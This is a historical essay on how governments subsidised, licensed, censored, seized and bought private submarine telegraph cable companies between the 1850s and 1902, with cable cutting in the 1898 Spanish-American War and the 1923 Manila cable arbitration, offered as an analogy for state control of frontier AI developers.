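# Government control of private submarine telegraph cables, and what it suggests about private AI systems in a crisis

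## How the cable companies worked, and seven ways a state could control them

A submarine telegraph cable is an insulated copper wire on the seabed that carries coded electrical signals between two shores. The first one to give regular service joined Dover and Calais in 1851, and the Atlantic had a dependable cable from 1866. Before cables, news crossed the sea by ship. *Submarine Telegraph Companies* (Harris 2024), a working draft, reproduces estimates of how long a message took to reach London. From New York it took 32 days in 1820, 13 in 1860 and 2 in 1870. From Bombay it took 145, 26 and 3 days in the same years.

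Private companies laid and ran most of the long cables. Governments wanted the service badly enough to pay for it but worried about who else was using it, since the same wire might carry a merchant's order for cotton and a foreign ambassador's report. Between the 1850s and about 1950 they subsidised cable companies, licensed them, read their traffic, cut their wires, ran their offices for a time and in some countries bought them out. Governments now face a comparable choice over the private companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The history of the cables provides about a century of evidence on what states did when a private network mattered to their security.

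### The parts of a cable system

The Commercial Cable Company, one of two American firms that owned the busiest Atlantic cables, described the cable system in *How Submarine Cables Are Made, Laid, Operated and Repaired* (1915). Makers wrapped a strand of copper wires in gutta-percha, a tree gum from South-East Asia that lasts for decades in cold water, then added brass tape to keep out boring worms, tarred jute, and an armour of iron wire. Deep-water cable was about an inch thick and weighed two and a half tons a mile. The heaviest type, for icy coasts, was four and a half inches thick and weighed about sixty tons a mile.

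A cable came up the beach in a trench to a hut, then ran to a landing station, where staff received messages or passed them on. The company's station at Far Rockaway, on Long Island, took in seven Atlantic cables. Operators sent each letter as a pattern of positive and negative pulses of no more than 60 volts. At the far end, a fine glass siphon drew the signal as a wavy ink line on paper tape, which a trained clerk could read. Signals weakened and blurred with distance, so companies split long routes into sections joined at relay stations, often on islands. Until automatic relays were introduced, operators at each relay station read every message and resent it by hand.

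When a cable broke, electricians on shore located the break by measuring the cable's resistance. If the copper had a resistance of 2 ohms a mile and the test showed 800 ohms, the break was 400 miles out. A repair ship then steamed to the spot, dragged an iron grapnel along the bottom until it hooked the cable, hauled up the two ends in turn and spliced in a new length. The company's ship *Mackay-Bennett* once spent 90 days at sea on a single repair. Few ships could do this work. The encyclopaedia article *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* counts 49 worldwide in 1921.

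### Where control lay

No government controlled the deep seabed. Harris argues that a state could not in practice expropriate or regulate a cable on the high seas, only its coastal terminals, and that companies could to some extent move those terminals away from strict governments. A state's power over a cable therefore came mostly from the landing station, where messages were written out on paper in an office that officials could enter. There, an official could read a message, hold it back or send another ahead of it without disrupting the rest of the system.

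The companies had less room to escape state control than Harris suggests. A cable had to land on two shores, and a long one also needed relay stations in between. Headrick points out in *Radio Versus Cable* that many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies, which gave the British government the power to read, censor or ban other countries' telegrams. A relay station on a small island served this purpose as well as a terminal in a capital city.

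Britain accepted a slower line to keep its relay stations out of foreign hands. The longest stretch of cable without a relay station ran from Vancouver to Fanning Island in the Pacific. The Kaipara and Waitemata Echo's *Ten Times Round the Globe* (1914), a New Zealand newspaper item, attributes its length to a British rule that cables could land only on British soil. According to *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, this section of 3,458 nautical miles limited the speed of the whole line to Australia and New Zealand.

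Cable ships gave a navy the cruder power to disable a line it could not govern, because the gear that raised a cable for repair could also cut it. Headrick thinks this danger, together with the cost of cables, made the French and German attempts at rival networks hopeless.

A state that seized a cable station also needed people who could operate it. In 1915 the British Post Office, which had little experience beyond short Channel lines, needed contractors and staff of the Eastern Telegraph Company, the largest British cable firm, to teach its people how to operate a long cable. Cable companies also depended on inland telegraph lines, which could give the private firm that owned them bargaining power. *Communication and empire* (Winseck and Pike, 2008) describes how the American telegraph company Western Union, with its huge land network, set its own terms when it joined the Atlantic companies'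 cartel in 1882.

### Who owned the cables around 1914

The most detailed count for 1914 comes from an international register of cables. A German statistical handbook reprinted the figures in the 1930s. The count lists each private company under the country where its management was based.

| Country | Nautical miles, 1914 | Share of world total | State-owned part (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
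| Britain | 152,232 | 53.1% | 2,909 |
| United States | 51,337 | 17.9% | none listed |
| France | 26,595 | 9.3% | 12,348 |
| Germany | 23,286 | 8.1% | 2,774 |
| Denmark | 9,790 | 3.4% | 459 |
| All others | 23,364 | 8.2% | 23,336 |
| World | 286,604 | 100% | 41,826 |

Private companies thus held about 85 per cent of the mileage. The true share was slightly lower, because the handbook counts the Pacific Cable Board, which ran a cable for the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments, as a private British owner. Winseck and Pike likewise put state ownership below 20 per cent in 1910. Governments administered most of the separate cables, about 2,540 of the world's 3,000 or so in 1921 according to *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, but these were mostly short, and companies owned most of the ocean cables.

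Other figures from the time differ, sometimes widely. A week into the First World War, the Hawera & Normanby Star's *The War* (1914) gave Britain 160,000 miles of cable and Germany only 10,000. The German number was probably years out of date. *Der Weltverkehr und seine Mittel* (Merckel, 1913), a German handbook on transport and communications, put the country's cables at 40,920 kilometres in 1912, or about 22,100 nautical miles, up from 6,186 kilometres at the start of 1900. The Commercial Cable Company claimed a world total of more than 322,000 nautical miles in 1914, 12 per cent above the register, but did not explain how it counted.

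Estimates differ most for Britain. Headrick gives British firms 56.2 per cent of the network in 1908, close to the register's figure. Ahvenainen's *The Far Eastern Telegraphs* (1981) puts the "British or British-owned" share at about 80 per cent until the war. Hidden ownership explains some of the difference, since the Eastern company and its associates controlled both the Danish firm that operated the land line across Russia to China and the American firm that operated the cable from San Francisco to Asia. But adding all the Danish cable and the roughly 10,000 miles of the American Pacific line to the British total raises it only to about 60 per cent. A little over half is the safer figure for 1914.

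The owner's nationality was a poor guide to who ran a cable. Hansard (1919), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists seventeen cables between Europe and North America. American companies operated thirteen of them, seven that they owned and six that they leased from British companies. Most of the Atlantic cables landed in Newfoundland, which was British territory. A cable could have British shareholders and American managers, and the British government could still choose to censor its messages.

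Cartels also made the national divisions between companies less clear. Winseck and Pike show that companies of different nations fixed rates and divided revenue among themselves. When the French state took over a South American cable company from the Eastern group in 1902, the company stayed in the cartel with its former owner.

### Seven forms of state control

One party could own a cable, another could operate it, and a third could decide which messages it carried. The easiest way to tell the forms of state control apart is to ask who did each. The examples here use an invented company, Meridian Telegraph, which has one cable from a mainland port to an island.

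A subsidy is a regular public payment to a private cable company, usually in return for service or for priority for official messages. A guarantee is a government's promise to pay investors a fixed return, whether or not the cable works. The treasury might pay Meridian £20,000 a year to keep the island connected, or promise its shareholders a 5 per cent return even if the cable fails in its first month.

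A landing licence is a government's permission to bring a cable ashore, often with conditions. For example, a government might let Meridian land a cable only if the company never sells to a foreign owner. In Britain, the Board of Trade and the Post Office granted these licences together, as Hansard (1923) records. The United States had a settled policy of official control over landings from 1869, according to the law-journal note *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States*.

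Under censorship, officials read, delay, stop or forbid messages on a system that its owner still runs. For example, a naval officer in Meridian's island office strikes out a shipping agent's list of vessels in port. A priority order legally requires the company to serve the government before its other customers, but nobody has to read the messages. So the war ministry's three hundred telegrams go first, and Meridian's merchants wait until Thursday.

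In temporary possession, or requisition, the state takes legal control of a private system for a limited time and owes compensation, but the owner keeps the title. For example, the postmaster-general runs Meridian until the war ends and pays its shareholders a rent. In nationalisation, the state takes lasting ownership, normally by law and with payment. Parliament buys out the shareholders, and Meridian becomes a branch of the Post Office.

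Capture happens in wars between states, when one side takes, diverts or cuts the other's cable. For example, an enemy cruiser might hook Meridian's line, cut it and run one end to an enemy station.

| Form of control | Who owns | Who operates | Who decides what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or guarantee | Company | Company | Company, apart from any service it has promised in return |
| Landing licence | Company | Company | Company, within the licence conditions |
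| Censorship | Company | Company | The censor |
| Priority order | Company | Company | The state sets the order of sending; the company handles the rest |
| Temporary possession | Company | The state, with whatever staff it keeps on | The state |
| Capture or cutting | In dispute until a peace settlement | The captor, or nobody if the cable lies cut | The captor, or nobody |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state | The state |

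Censorship is the best value for the state of the forms of control in this table. It lets the state decide which messages get through, the most important decision in a crisis, while the company keeps paying for, repairing and staffing the cable. An account that looks only for changes of ownership will miss it. The seven forms also don't run neatly from mild to severe. Refusing a landing licence can stop a cable before it carries any messages, while a few weeks of censorship may do the owner little harm. A state can also use several forms at once, and a company that already has a subsidy and a licence may be censored from the first day of a war.

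"Commandeering" is narrower than "control". It covers compelled use and temporary possession of private property for a public purpose, so it includes priority orders and requisition but not subsidies, licences or voluntary sales.

### Compute, model weights and frontier developers

Comparing AI companies with cable companies requires three terms. Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and electric power that companies use to train and run AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file; anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable models of its time.

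The questions of who owns the system, who operates it and who makes the decisions also apply to AI, though the answers may involve more firms. A frontier developer can own its weights and run them on somebody else's chips, much as Western Union operated cables that belonged to British shareholders. A government that wanted control would have to choose between the chips, the weights and the staff who know how to use them.

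Cable companies operated with subsidies and landing licences in peacetime. It is harder to explain when governments went beyond these to censorship, compulsion, seizure or purchase, what law they relied on, and whether the owners got their cables back.

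## 1850 to 1890: public money for private cables, and the first state purchases

Governments in the 1850s wanted long cables but did not want to own them. Nobody yet knew whether a wire two thousand miles long would keep working on the ocean floor, so any government offering money had to decide who would pay if the cable failed. Britain decided this differently for two cables planned within a couple of years of each other, and its terms for the second cost the public money until 1908.

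### The Atlantic cable of 1858

Cyrus Field, an American businessman, went to London in 1856 to promote a cable from Ireland to Newfoundland, and approached the government before he had a company to lay it. *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*, by his brother Henry Field, reprints the offer the Treasury made on 20 November. Britain would provide ships to survey the route and would look favourably on a request for ships to lay the cable. Once the line was open, it would pay the company £14,000 a year, equal to 4 per cent of the expected capital of £350,000, to carry official messages. When profits could support a 6 per cent dividend, the payment would drop to £10,000 a year for 25 years. In return, British official messages would go first, with equal priority for American ones if the US government made a similar agreement, and the company would need Treasury consent to raise its prices.

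The U.S. Congress authorised a matching contract on 3 March 1857, with up to two ships and up to $70,000 a year, falling to $50,000 on the same terms. Both ends of the cable would land on British territory, and Congress insisted that Americans have the same rights over it as British subjects.

Under the Treasury's terms, Britain owed about £270 a week, and only while the line was "in working order". HMS *Agamemnon* and USS *Niagara* completed the cable on 5 August 1858, after two failed attempts. It soon went dead, and nobody could repair it. Harris puts the capital lost at £460,000. Because Britain's payments were tied to service, nearly the whole loss, apart from the use of the ships, fell on the shareholders.

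The company then asked for a guarantee that did not depend on success. According to Hansard, Benjamin Disraeli, the chancellor of the exchequer, told the Commons in February 1859 that the government had refused and offered a conditional guarantee instead. Private investors demanded high returns for taking the risk. After another cable broke in 1865, the promoters formed the Anglo-American Telegraph Company to finance the attempt that succeeded in 1866. Harris shows that its shareholders were entitled to £150,000 a year on capital of £600,000, a return of 25 per cent.

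### The Red Sea guarantee

The government took the opposite course on the route to India. News of the Indian rebellion of 1857 had taken six weeks to reach London. That year, promoters tried to raise money for a cable by offering a conditional 5 per cent return from the East India Company, which then governed much of India, but the public would not invest. According to The Spectator's *The Red Sea Telegraph Company*, the promoters' successor, the Red Sea and India Telegraph Company, refused to begin without a firmer promise.

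Lord Derby's government guaranteed investors at least 4.5 per cent a year for fifty years on a capital of £800,000. Disraeli later told the Commons that the only test was whether the cable, when new, worked successfully for thirty days, a period ministers had raised from the ten days first proposed.

On paper, the government got a good deal. Hansard for July 1859 lists priority for government messages, control of prices, two official directors, any profits above 10 per cent, and the right to take possession of the line if the company stopped operating it. Sir Stafford Northcote, who had been at the Treasury under Derby, defended the bargain as a way to reach India without depending on a foreign government.

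Many MPs learned the terms late. The measure had gone through the Commons as a private bill, a procedure meant for the business of particular companies and localities, and it included the contract only after the House of Lords insisted. On 11 July 1859 Sir James Graham asked the Commons to wait a fortnight and study it. William Gladstone, by then chancellor, supported him. Supporters of the bill answered that the company had already spent more than half its capital relying on the promise, and the House rejected the delay by 177 votes to 130.

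Contractors finished the line to Karachi in February 1860. Each of its six sections worked for the minimum term, but according to Hansard the entire line did not. Accounts differ on whether a message ever travelled the whole way. The Spectator reported that some did, while Harris says in one place that a few got through and in another that none did. The sections then failed one after another, and by early 1861 Gladstone was describing five of the six as useless.

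Thirty days was too short to test a cable meant to last for decades. The company had also held back £25,000 from its contractors until the cable had worked for the same thirty days. Once the cable passed, the contractors had little to lose if it failed later, and the shareholders expected their 4.5 per cent even if it did.

The government's lawyers advised that the contract, as drafted, did not oblige the state to pay for a failed line. Gladstone chose not to rely on that advice. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that investors had subscribed on the understanding that the guarantee would survive a failure, and he asked Parliament to write that understanding into law. Sir George Lewis, a cabinet colleague, was less sure because he saw no evidence that either side had imagined a total failure. Parliament passed the change in 1861. In 1862 it replaced the dividend with a fixed annuity,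 as part of an arrangement that let a new company try to revive the line.

A return of 4.5 per cent on £800,000 is £36,000 a year, or £1.8 million over fifty years, more than twice the capital. India apparently paid half. A minister told the Commons in 1899 that India's share was £18,027 a year and that the last payment was due on 4 August 1908. Hansard prints the Indian total since 1865 as £512,918, but 34 payments of £18,027 make £612,918, so the printed figure is probably a slip. Hansard also records Gladstone mentioning an annuity of £32,000 in 1862, which does not match the later payments.

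Adding up fifty years of payments overstates the burden, because a pound due in 1908 was worth much less than a pound in 1859. Discounted at 3.5 per cent, the rate at which ministers expected to borrow ten years later, the promised payments were worth about £844,000 at the start, slightly more than the company's whole capital. The MP Henry Baillie said in the 1859 debate that on such terms the government would have done better to make the line itself.

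A state-built cable would presumably have failed too, but the government could have decided for itself whether to repair it. Gladstone said in 1862 that the government had no means of removing the old company without its consent, and that the terms it received were "perhaps, more liberal" than it deserved.

The two failures led the Board of Trade and the Atlantic company to set up a joint committee, with four members from each, to find out why cables stopped working. It reported that companies had laid 11,364 miles of submarine cable, of which little over 3,000 still worked. The state also ran some cables itself. The *Memorandum on the Indo-European Telegraph Department* describes a government department replacing an 1864 cable in the Persian Gulf in 1885.

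In 1876 the Treasury refused to help pay for a cable to South Africa, citing the Red Sea line as one of the cases that discouraged it from departing from private enterprise. It preferred to wait until the route could attract private capital. By 1885, however, Britain was paying £19,000 a year towards a cable along the West African coast that had poor commercial prospects but some strategic value.

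### Buying the inland telegraphs

While the Treasury was growing wary of cables, the Post Office was preparing to buy the telegraph companies inside Britain. Parliament stated in the preamble to *The Telegraph Act, 1868* that the existing service was insufficient, that many districts had none, and that the state could provide one that was cheaper, faster and more widely spread. Ministers complained that companies put their offices at railway stations on the edges of towns and charged more for longer distances. They did not base their case on war or security. The Post Office planned to serve 3,776 places instead of 1,882 and to charge one shilling for twenty words anywhere in the country.

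Harris gives a different reason: the government had been unable to regulate the companies effectively. Newspaper owners complained to a parliamentary committee that the companies controlled both the collection and the sending of news, and the chancellor, George Ward Hunt, said that companies had threatened customers who would not side with them over the bill.

MPs worried that under state ownership, post office clerks might read telegrams and officials might pass off private messages as government business to get them sent first. In response, the committee made breaching secrecy a criminal offence and required officials to stamp priority messages as such and keep them on file for a year.

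The sale was formally voluntary. Shareholders had to approve it by two thirds of the votes at a meeting, and the Post Office then had to buy if the company asked. But the companies were under considerable pressure to sell. BT's *Private telegraph companies* says that the largest firm, the Electric and International, opposed nationalisation, and a company that refused to sell would have faced a state competitor with an office in every town. In 1868 the committee voted six to one against giving the Post Office a legal monopoly, but ministers asked for one a year later.

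The government also paid generously. The companies rejected an offer based on the capital they had spent, with additions for future growth and for compulsory sale, and accepted twenty times their net profit in the year to June 1868. Hunt defended this price, arguing that profits were growing by about 10 per cent a year.

Estimates of the cost rose quickly. According to a *Times* report reprinted in *Den norsk-skotske Kabel*, a Norwegian book about another cable, officials first estimated £2.4 million and then £3 million. Hunt gave the Commons a figure of £4 million, and by July 1868 his upper limit was £6 million. Hansard records his explanation that the first figure covered only inland lines, while the state was now also buying cables to the Continent and permanent rights to run wires along the railways.

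According to Hansard for July 1869, the companies had claimed £7,036,037, which government accountants cut to £5,715,047. Ministers added £700,000 for the railways' telegraph business, £300,000 for new lines and preliminary expenses, and a little for smaller claims, for a total of £6.75 million.

The Post Office took over in early 1870. Grace's Guide's *Postal Telegraphs* reports that the state created £10,948,173 of stock to compensate the owners, 62 per cent more than the 1869 figure. The total probably also includes the cost of extending the network, since Harris puts the payments to owners at about £8 million. The railways accounted for much of the overrun, because their rights cost about £2 million instead of £700,000. At 3.5 per cent, interest on the whole stock came to about £383,000 a year, more than the £314,354 annual profit that ministers had forecast.

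### Why the ocean cables stayed private

In the 1868 Act, Parliament barred the Post Office from buying the Atlantic Telegraph Company or the Anglo-American. Harris attributes the exclusion to their mainly international business. The case for buying the inland firms, which included the complaint that they had too few offices in country towns, also hardly applied to companies with cables to Newfoundland.

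Some of the inland companies owned short cables to the Continent, so the Post Office was about to acquire those cables too. Hunt told the Commons that these cables depended on contracts with foreign telegraph companies, and that rights might conflict if the state began to operate them. The government therefore planned to lease them to the Submarine Telegraph Company, the private firm that already ran the Dover to Calais line.

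The purchase of the inland lines still gave the state power over the ocean companies, which needed those lines to reach London. One of the new companies landed its cable at Porthcurno in Cornwall and relied on the government granting it exclusive use of a land line from there to London.

### John Pender and the Eastern Telegraph Company

That company belonged to John Pender, a Manchester businessman and a director of the Atlantic company who had helped create the leading cable-making firm. Between 1868 and 1870 he and his associates formed four companies to connect Britain to India by sea. Harris suggests that they split the route so that the failure of one section would not ruin the rest, though he has found no direct evidence of Pender's motives.

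| Company | Formed | Capital | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Mediterranean | May 1868 | £260,000 | Malta to Alexandria |
| British-Indian Submarine | January 1869 | £1,200,000 | Suez to Aden and Bombay |
| Falmouth, Gibraltar and Malta | July 1869 | £760,000 | Cornwall to Gibraltar and Malta |
| Marseilles, Algiers and Malta | February 1870 | £200,000 | Marseilles to Algeria and Malta |

The largest of the four followed much of the route of the failed Red Sea cable, this time with no public investment. About a dozen of Pender's friends put up £380,000, and he gave a personal guarantee to encourage others. The cable-makers took £460,000 of their £1 million fee in shares. The line opened in March 1870, when British and Indian taxpayers still had 38 years of payments to make on the Red Sea cable.

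Harris argues that nationalising the inland companies helped Pender greatly, because it left their shareholders with cash and closed off the domestic telegraph as an investment. The dates only partly support this. Pender formed the first company before the 1868 Act passed, and the second a year before the Post Office took over the inland lines. When he formed the third, in July 1869, ministers were still asking Parliament for power to raise the purchase money. Investors may have bought cable shares expecting to be paid for their inland shares, and Harris says only that some of them may have been inclined towards telegraph companies.

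The money could more easily have reached the three companies that Pender launched in 1869 and 1870 to extend the line to Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia. Their combined capital was £1,645,000. The prospect of state purchase probably made cables more attractive to investors, but it is uncertain how much money moved from one industry to the other.

On 1 June 1872 Pender merged the four companies on the India route into the Eastern Telegraph Company, with a capital of £3.8 million. A year later he merged the three companies further east. By 1892 Eastern led a group that operated about 113,000 kilometres of cable, nearly 46 per cent of the world total. The British state had paid to take one private telegraph network into public ownership, while a much larger one was growing offshore under the control of a single group.

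### The Channel cables, 1890

The Submarine Telegraph Company stayed in business for twenty years after the inland purchase. By then it had laid lines to France, Belgium, Germany and Denmark. Its position between governments had long been awkward. In 1859 Northcote complained that it had promised priority to the French state's messages. In 1868 the parliamentary committee had accepted the plan to lease it the government's cables, but left open the possibility that the Post Office would one day work them itself.

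In 1890 the Post Office took over the company's cables and other assets. This put the short lines to the Continent in public hands, where the inland telegraphs already were. Most of the long ocean cables remained private until Parliament nationalised Cable and Wireless, the successor to Pender's group, after the Second World War.

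## 1884 to 1913: cable cutting and censorship in smaller wars, and plans for a larger one

Twenty-six states signed a convention in Paris on 14 March 1884 to protect cables on the high seas. It took effect in 1888. Under the terms in the National Security Archive's *Protection of Submarine Cables*, members had to punish anyone who broke a cable on purpose or through culpable negligence, unless the crew was trying to save its ship or lives. Other vessels had to stay at least a nautical mile from a ship repairing a cable. A fisherman who gave up a net or anchor to avoid damaging a cable could claim the cost from the cable's owner.

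The convention applied only outside territorial waters, so each country kept control of its own coastal waters, where cables came ashore. Under Article 15, the rules would "in no wise affect the liberty of action of belligerents", so the convention protected cables from trawlers but did not stop navies from cutting them in wartime.

### Cutting Spain's cables in 1898

The United States went to war with Spain in April 1898. Spain relied on cables to communicate with Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines, and British and French companies owned several of them. In an 1896 war plan quoted in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Telegraphy and Cable Cutting*, the American lieutenant William Kimball proposed cutting the cables on both coasts of Cuba and using cruisers to prevent repairs.

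On 25 April the navy secretary, Long, ordered the fleet to leave cables alone until further notice (*John D. Long to Rear Admiral William T. Sampson*). Three days later Taylor asked whether to destroy the cables at Santiago and Guantánamo (*Captain Henry C. Taylor to Secretary of the Navy John D. Long*), and Long told him to wait. Neither order gives a reason, but a working cable was also a source of intelligence. Western Union's superintendent at Key West, in Florida, could communicate secretly with his operators in Havana. On 19 May Willever passed on what one of the superintendent's informants had told him (*John Calvin Willever to Morrell Marean*).

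Cable cutting began in May, with ships not designed for the work. The Army also tried, chartering a foreign ship and, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, making Western Union's Key West manager a captain in the Signal Service. A 1904 article from the U.S. Naval Institute called the Army's attempts a complete failure. Naval writers were not impartial, since the two services had quarrelled over control of the cables until President William McKinley decided for the Army. But the Navy did make the important cuts off southern Cuba.

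| Cable | Owner | What American forces did | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manila to Hong Kong | Eastern Extension (British) | Cut it in Manila Bay on 2 May | Refused |
| Manila to Capiz, in the central Philippines | Eastern Extension (British) | Cut it in Manila Bay on 23 May | Refused |
| Lines linking places in Cuba | Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company (British) | Cut them on 11 May and 11 July | Refused |
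| Guantánamo to Cap-Haïtien, in Haiti | Compagnie Française des Câbles Télégraphiques (French) | Cut it, then had it restored for their own use | Paid |

They also tried to cut the lines from Santiago to Jamaica, but seem to have cut only an abandoned one.

British government lawyers concluded in a confidential 1900 paper that all the cable cutting in the war had apparently taken place in territorial waters. Brigadier General Adolphus Greely, the Army's chief signal officer, had decided in advance that American forces could destroy a neutral's cable as long as they did so within the enemy's jurisdiction. His rule kept the cutting outside the area covered by the 1884 convention, but it brought the boats within range of Spanish forts, whose fire sometimes caused heavy losses.

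Neither side cut a cable between two neutral places, though both used such cables constantly. The Spanish commander in Cuba sent messages to Madrid through the British colonies of Jamaica and Bermuda, and American cruisers sent reports to Washington from Jamaica. According to the Public Record Office paper, the United States never protested about the Spanish messages. For a time Spain talked of cutting all the transatlantic cables, but it never seriously tried.

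After American troops captured Guantánamo, the company repaired the French cable at American request and ran it to a cable ship, then to army headquarters near Santiago. The line operated under an American military censor. According to the Public Record Office paper, the line bypassed an office in neutral Haiti to speed up American traffic. Spain protested only when the company opened new offices on Spanish territory.

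### Censorship on American soil

Censorship started before the formal declaration of war. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the Navy took control of the cable offices in Key West on 23 April. Within three days, *Cable Arrangements* in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail reported that no telegram in secret language could pass to Havana.

On 25 April Greely, on the president's order, "constructively" took possession of the seven cable systems that ended in New York, meaning that the Army claimed legal possession without moving in. Company presidents promised in writing to follow Greely's directions, and assistants in each office swore to obey a military censor. In practice, the companies went on sending commercial messages, while the censor suppressed what he objected to, gathered information and gave military traffic priority.

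The legal basis for the American censorship was uncertain. The British lawyers in the Public Record Office paper had seen two descriptions of the statute. In one, it gave the chief signal officer control of military telegraph lines, and in the other, control of all telegraph and cable lines in the country during war. The narrower version would hardly cover a commercial cable to Ireland. The question was less urgent because the companies had promised in writing to comply, so nobody had to test the law against them.

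On 12 May Greely went further, treating several kinds of message useful to Spain as contraband of war and forbidding the transatlantic companies to carry them. British and French companies applied the order only to their short cables into the United States and the land lines beyond. They refused Spanish official telegrams on those lines but continued to carry them between Newfoundland and Ireland. Western Union and the Commercial Cable Company, both run from the United States, refused them on the whole Atlantic crossing, although their main cables also ran mostly between British shores. Spain's telegrams moved to the British companies, and the US government accepted this.

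Greely controlled a good deal of cable that never touched American soil, because he had power over the managers who ran it. He could have seized the foreign companies' American stations to make them comply, or cut their cables in American waters, but he did neither.

### The Manila cable and the award of 1923

Eastern Extension, which John Pender had formed in 1873 to run his group's lines beyond India, held Spanish concessions for the cables at Manila. On 1 May 1898 Commodore George Dewey destroyed or captured the Spanish warships in Manila Bay. He then proposed through the British consul that both sides use the cable to Hong Kong. The Spanish governor refused, and Dewey cut the cable the next morning. On 10 May the company obeyed a Spanish order to seal the Hong Kong end, so that Dewey could not use the line either.

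American diplomats then tried to buy back access to the cable. Hay, the ambassador in London, reported in *Mr. Hay to Mr. Day* that he had met the company's chairman, Lord Tweeddale. Tweeddale had already asked Spain to let him carry both sides' telegrams, but Spain had refused. The company could lose its concession if it defied the ban, so he wanted a formal American guarantee against every resulting loss.

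Washington also asked to land its own cable at Hong Kong. *Mr. Day to Mr. Hay*, written before Britain had answered, repeated Hay's warning that such concessions were regarded as a breach of neutrality. On 1 June Hay reported that Britain had refused. Dewey had to send his dispatches to Hong Kong by ship. In mid-August the company asked, through Hay, whether the Americans would object if it repaired the cable.

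The company had spent £912 5s 6d repairing its two Manila cables, and the British government took up its claim. A British-American tribunal rejected the claim on 9 November 1923. The United Nations' *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd. v. United States* (1923) reprints the award.

Britain conceded that the cutting was a proper military measure and that no treaty or rule in 1898 required payment. But it argued that fairness required compensation, that the United States had paid the French company, and that the tribunal could make a new rule if none existed.

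The tribunal agreed that no specific rule covered cables, but said that judges could reason from general principles. A navy at war may deprive its enemy of communication across the sea, and may stop neutrals who carry the enemy's dispatches. It saw no reason why the same navy should have to leave the enemy's telegraph cables alone.

They next considered whether a state could owe compensation for lawfully cutting a cable. When a government requisitions property, or uses a neutral's ship under the old right called angary, payment is a condition of its right to do so. They held that cutting an enemy's communications carries no such condition, so a state could owe money for using a neutral's cable but nothing for destroying it.

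Britain also argued that the company was neutral. The tribunal considered the company's Spanish concessions, which described the cables as works of public utility. The concessions required the company to put its stations in state offices, accept Spanish supervision and let Spain stop dangerous messages. The company operated at its own risk, in return for tax exemptions and a partial monopoly. It had also sealed a cable in neutral Hong Kong on Spain's instructions. The arbitrators concluded that it "could not act as a neutral, without violating its concession".

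The sealing is weaker evidence than they thought, because it happened eight days after Dewey cut the cable and Tweeddale had tried to serve both sides. But the concession terms were enough to support the conclusion without it. Under those terms, the company had also accepted the risk in exchange for its privileges, which answers the plea of fairness.

The tribunal said the French company had been paid for its services to American forces, and held that a government may treat one country's citizens better than another's. It refused to create a new rule. On the same day it rejected a claim for £8,174 17s 9d from the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, which it thought was even more clearly a Spanish public service.

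### Emergency clauses in British licences

Britain had written similar powers into its own arrangements. In 1898 the Law Officers, the government's senior legal advisers, said that a neutral state generally did not have to stop warring countries from using cables on its territory. According to the Public Record Office paper, they also advised that the government could control private telegraph companies only under an express provision in a statute or another document that bound the company.

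Parliament had created one such provision in the Telegraph Act of 1863 and extended it in 1866 to all incorporated telegraph companies. Officials added others to landing licences, colonial laws and subsidy contracts. A letter held by the National Library of New Zealand shows that by about 1870 British ministers would let a company land a cable at Singapore only if the government could take possession of it in an emergency, with reasonable compensation.

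The Board of Trade's licence to Western Union, for example, let a secretary of state take possession of the company's works in the United Kingdom by warrant if he believed that an emergency made it "expedient for the public service" to control its messages. The government could then use the works for its own service and allow as much ordinary traffic as it saw fit, while meeting the company's obligations to others. Or he could leave the works alone and appoint people to control the messages. A warrant lasted one week, but he could renew it for as long as he thought the emergency continued. The Treasury had to pay for lost profit and other damage, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute.

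The terms varied from place to place, as the texts in the Public Record Office paper show.

| Document | Time limit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Western Union licence | One week, renewable | Lost profit, damages and costs |
| South African subsidy contract, 1879 | As long as the government thinks necessary | Reasonable payment for all loss |
| Turks and Caicos Islands law, 1891 | One week, renewable, with reasons reported to the governor of Jamaica | Lost profit |
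| Jamaica law, 1898 | As long as the governor thinks necessary | Reasonable payment, excluding any assumed rise in receipts during government control |

War increased telegraph traffic. Without the exclusion in the Jamaican law, a company whose cable the government took because of a war could have claimed the extra profits it might have made from that war.

None of these clauses defined an emergency. Officials had usually taken the word to mean a war or civil disturbance affecting some part of the empire, though the lawyers thought it could cover more. The question arose in May 1898, when a Spanish warship put into Barbados. The governor used a local law of 1890 to make the cable company's clerk submit telegrams for inspection. He had a coded message from the American consul interpreted, found that it reported the arrival of a Spanish troopship, and refused to send it. The Law Officers later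 advised that a foreign warship in port did not justify censorship.

The episode raised the question of whether licences should also let the government censor messages to protect its neutrality in other countries' wars. The Post Office's solicitor drafted such a clause for two new Eastern Telegraph Company cables from Cornwall to Gibraltar. Ministers left it out, but made the company promise to accept it later if asked. Villiers put the question to the Law Officers in July 1900 (*Foreign Office to Law Officers*, 1900). They advised against the clause, because reserving the power would imply that a warring state's use of a neutral cable was a breach of neutrality. The lawyers who prepared the case had added a more self-interested reason, that a country with Britain's trade and navy gained most when neutral cables stayed open.

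### The South African War, 1899 to 1902

Britain was less willing to keep cables open in its own wars. Soon after fighting began with the two Boer republics in October 1899, it stopped all code and cipher telegrams for East and South Africa at Aden, a relay station on the main cable route from Europe. Aden was then governed from India, so the legal authority may have come from the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885, which allowed officials to censor messages without taking over the company.

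Soldiers controlled the cable offices in South Africa itself. A May 1900 report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes a chief censor who sat in the cable office, had no stake in the company's profits, and held more practical power than the British high commissioner, Sir Alfred Milner. Winston Churchill, then a war correspondent, complained of a two-day delay and a fifty-word limit, according to Bullard's *The War Correspondent*.

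The order at Aden also affected people who had nothing to do with the war. France, Germany and Portugal all had colonies on the eastern side of Africa, and their telegrams passed along British cables. Banning codes took away secrecy and raised the cost, because merchants used codes to fit long messages into a few expensive words. France and Germany complained. Britain could cite the international telegraph convention of St Petersburg, which allowed any member to suspend service on particular lines, or for particular kinds of message, if it told the other members at once. The convention did not require the suspension to be reasonable.

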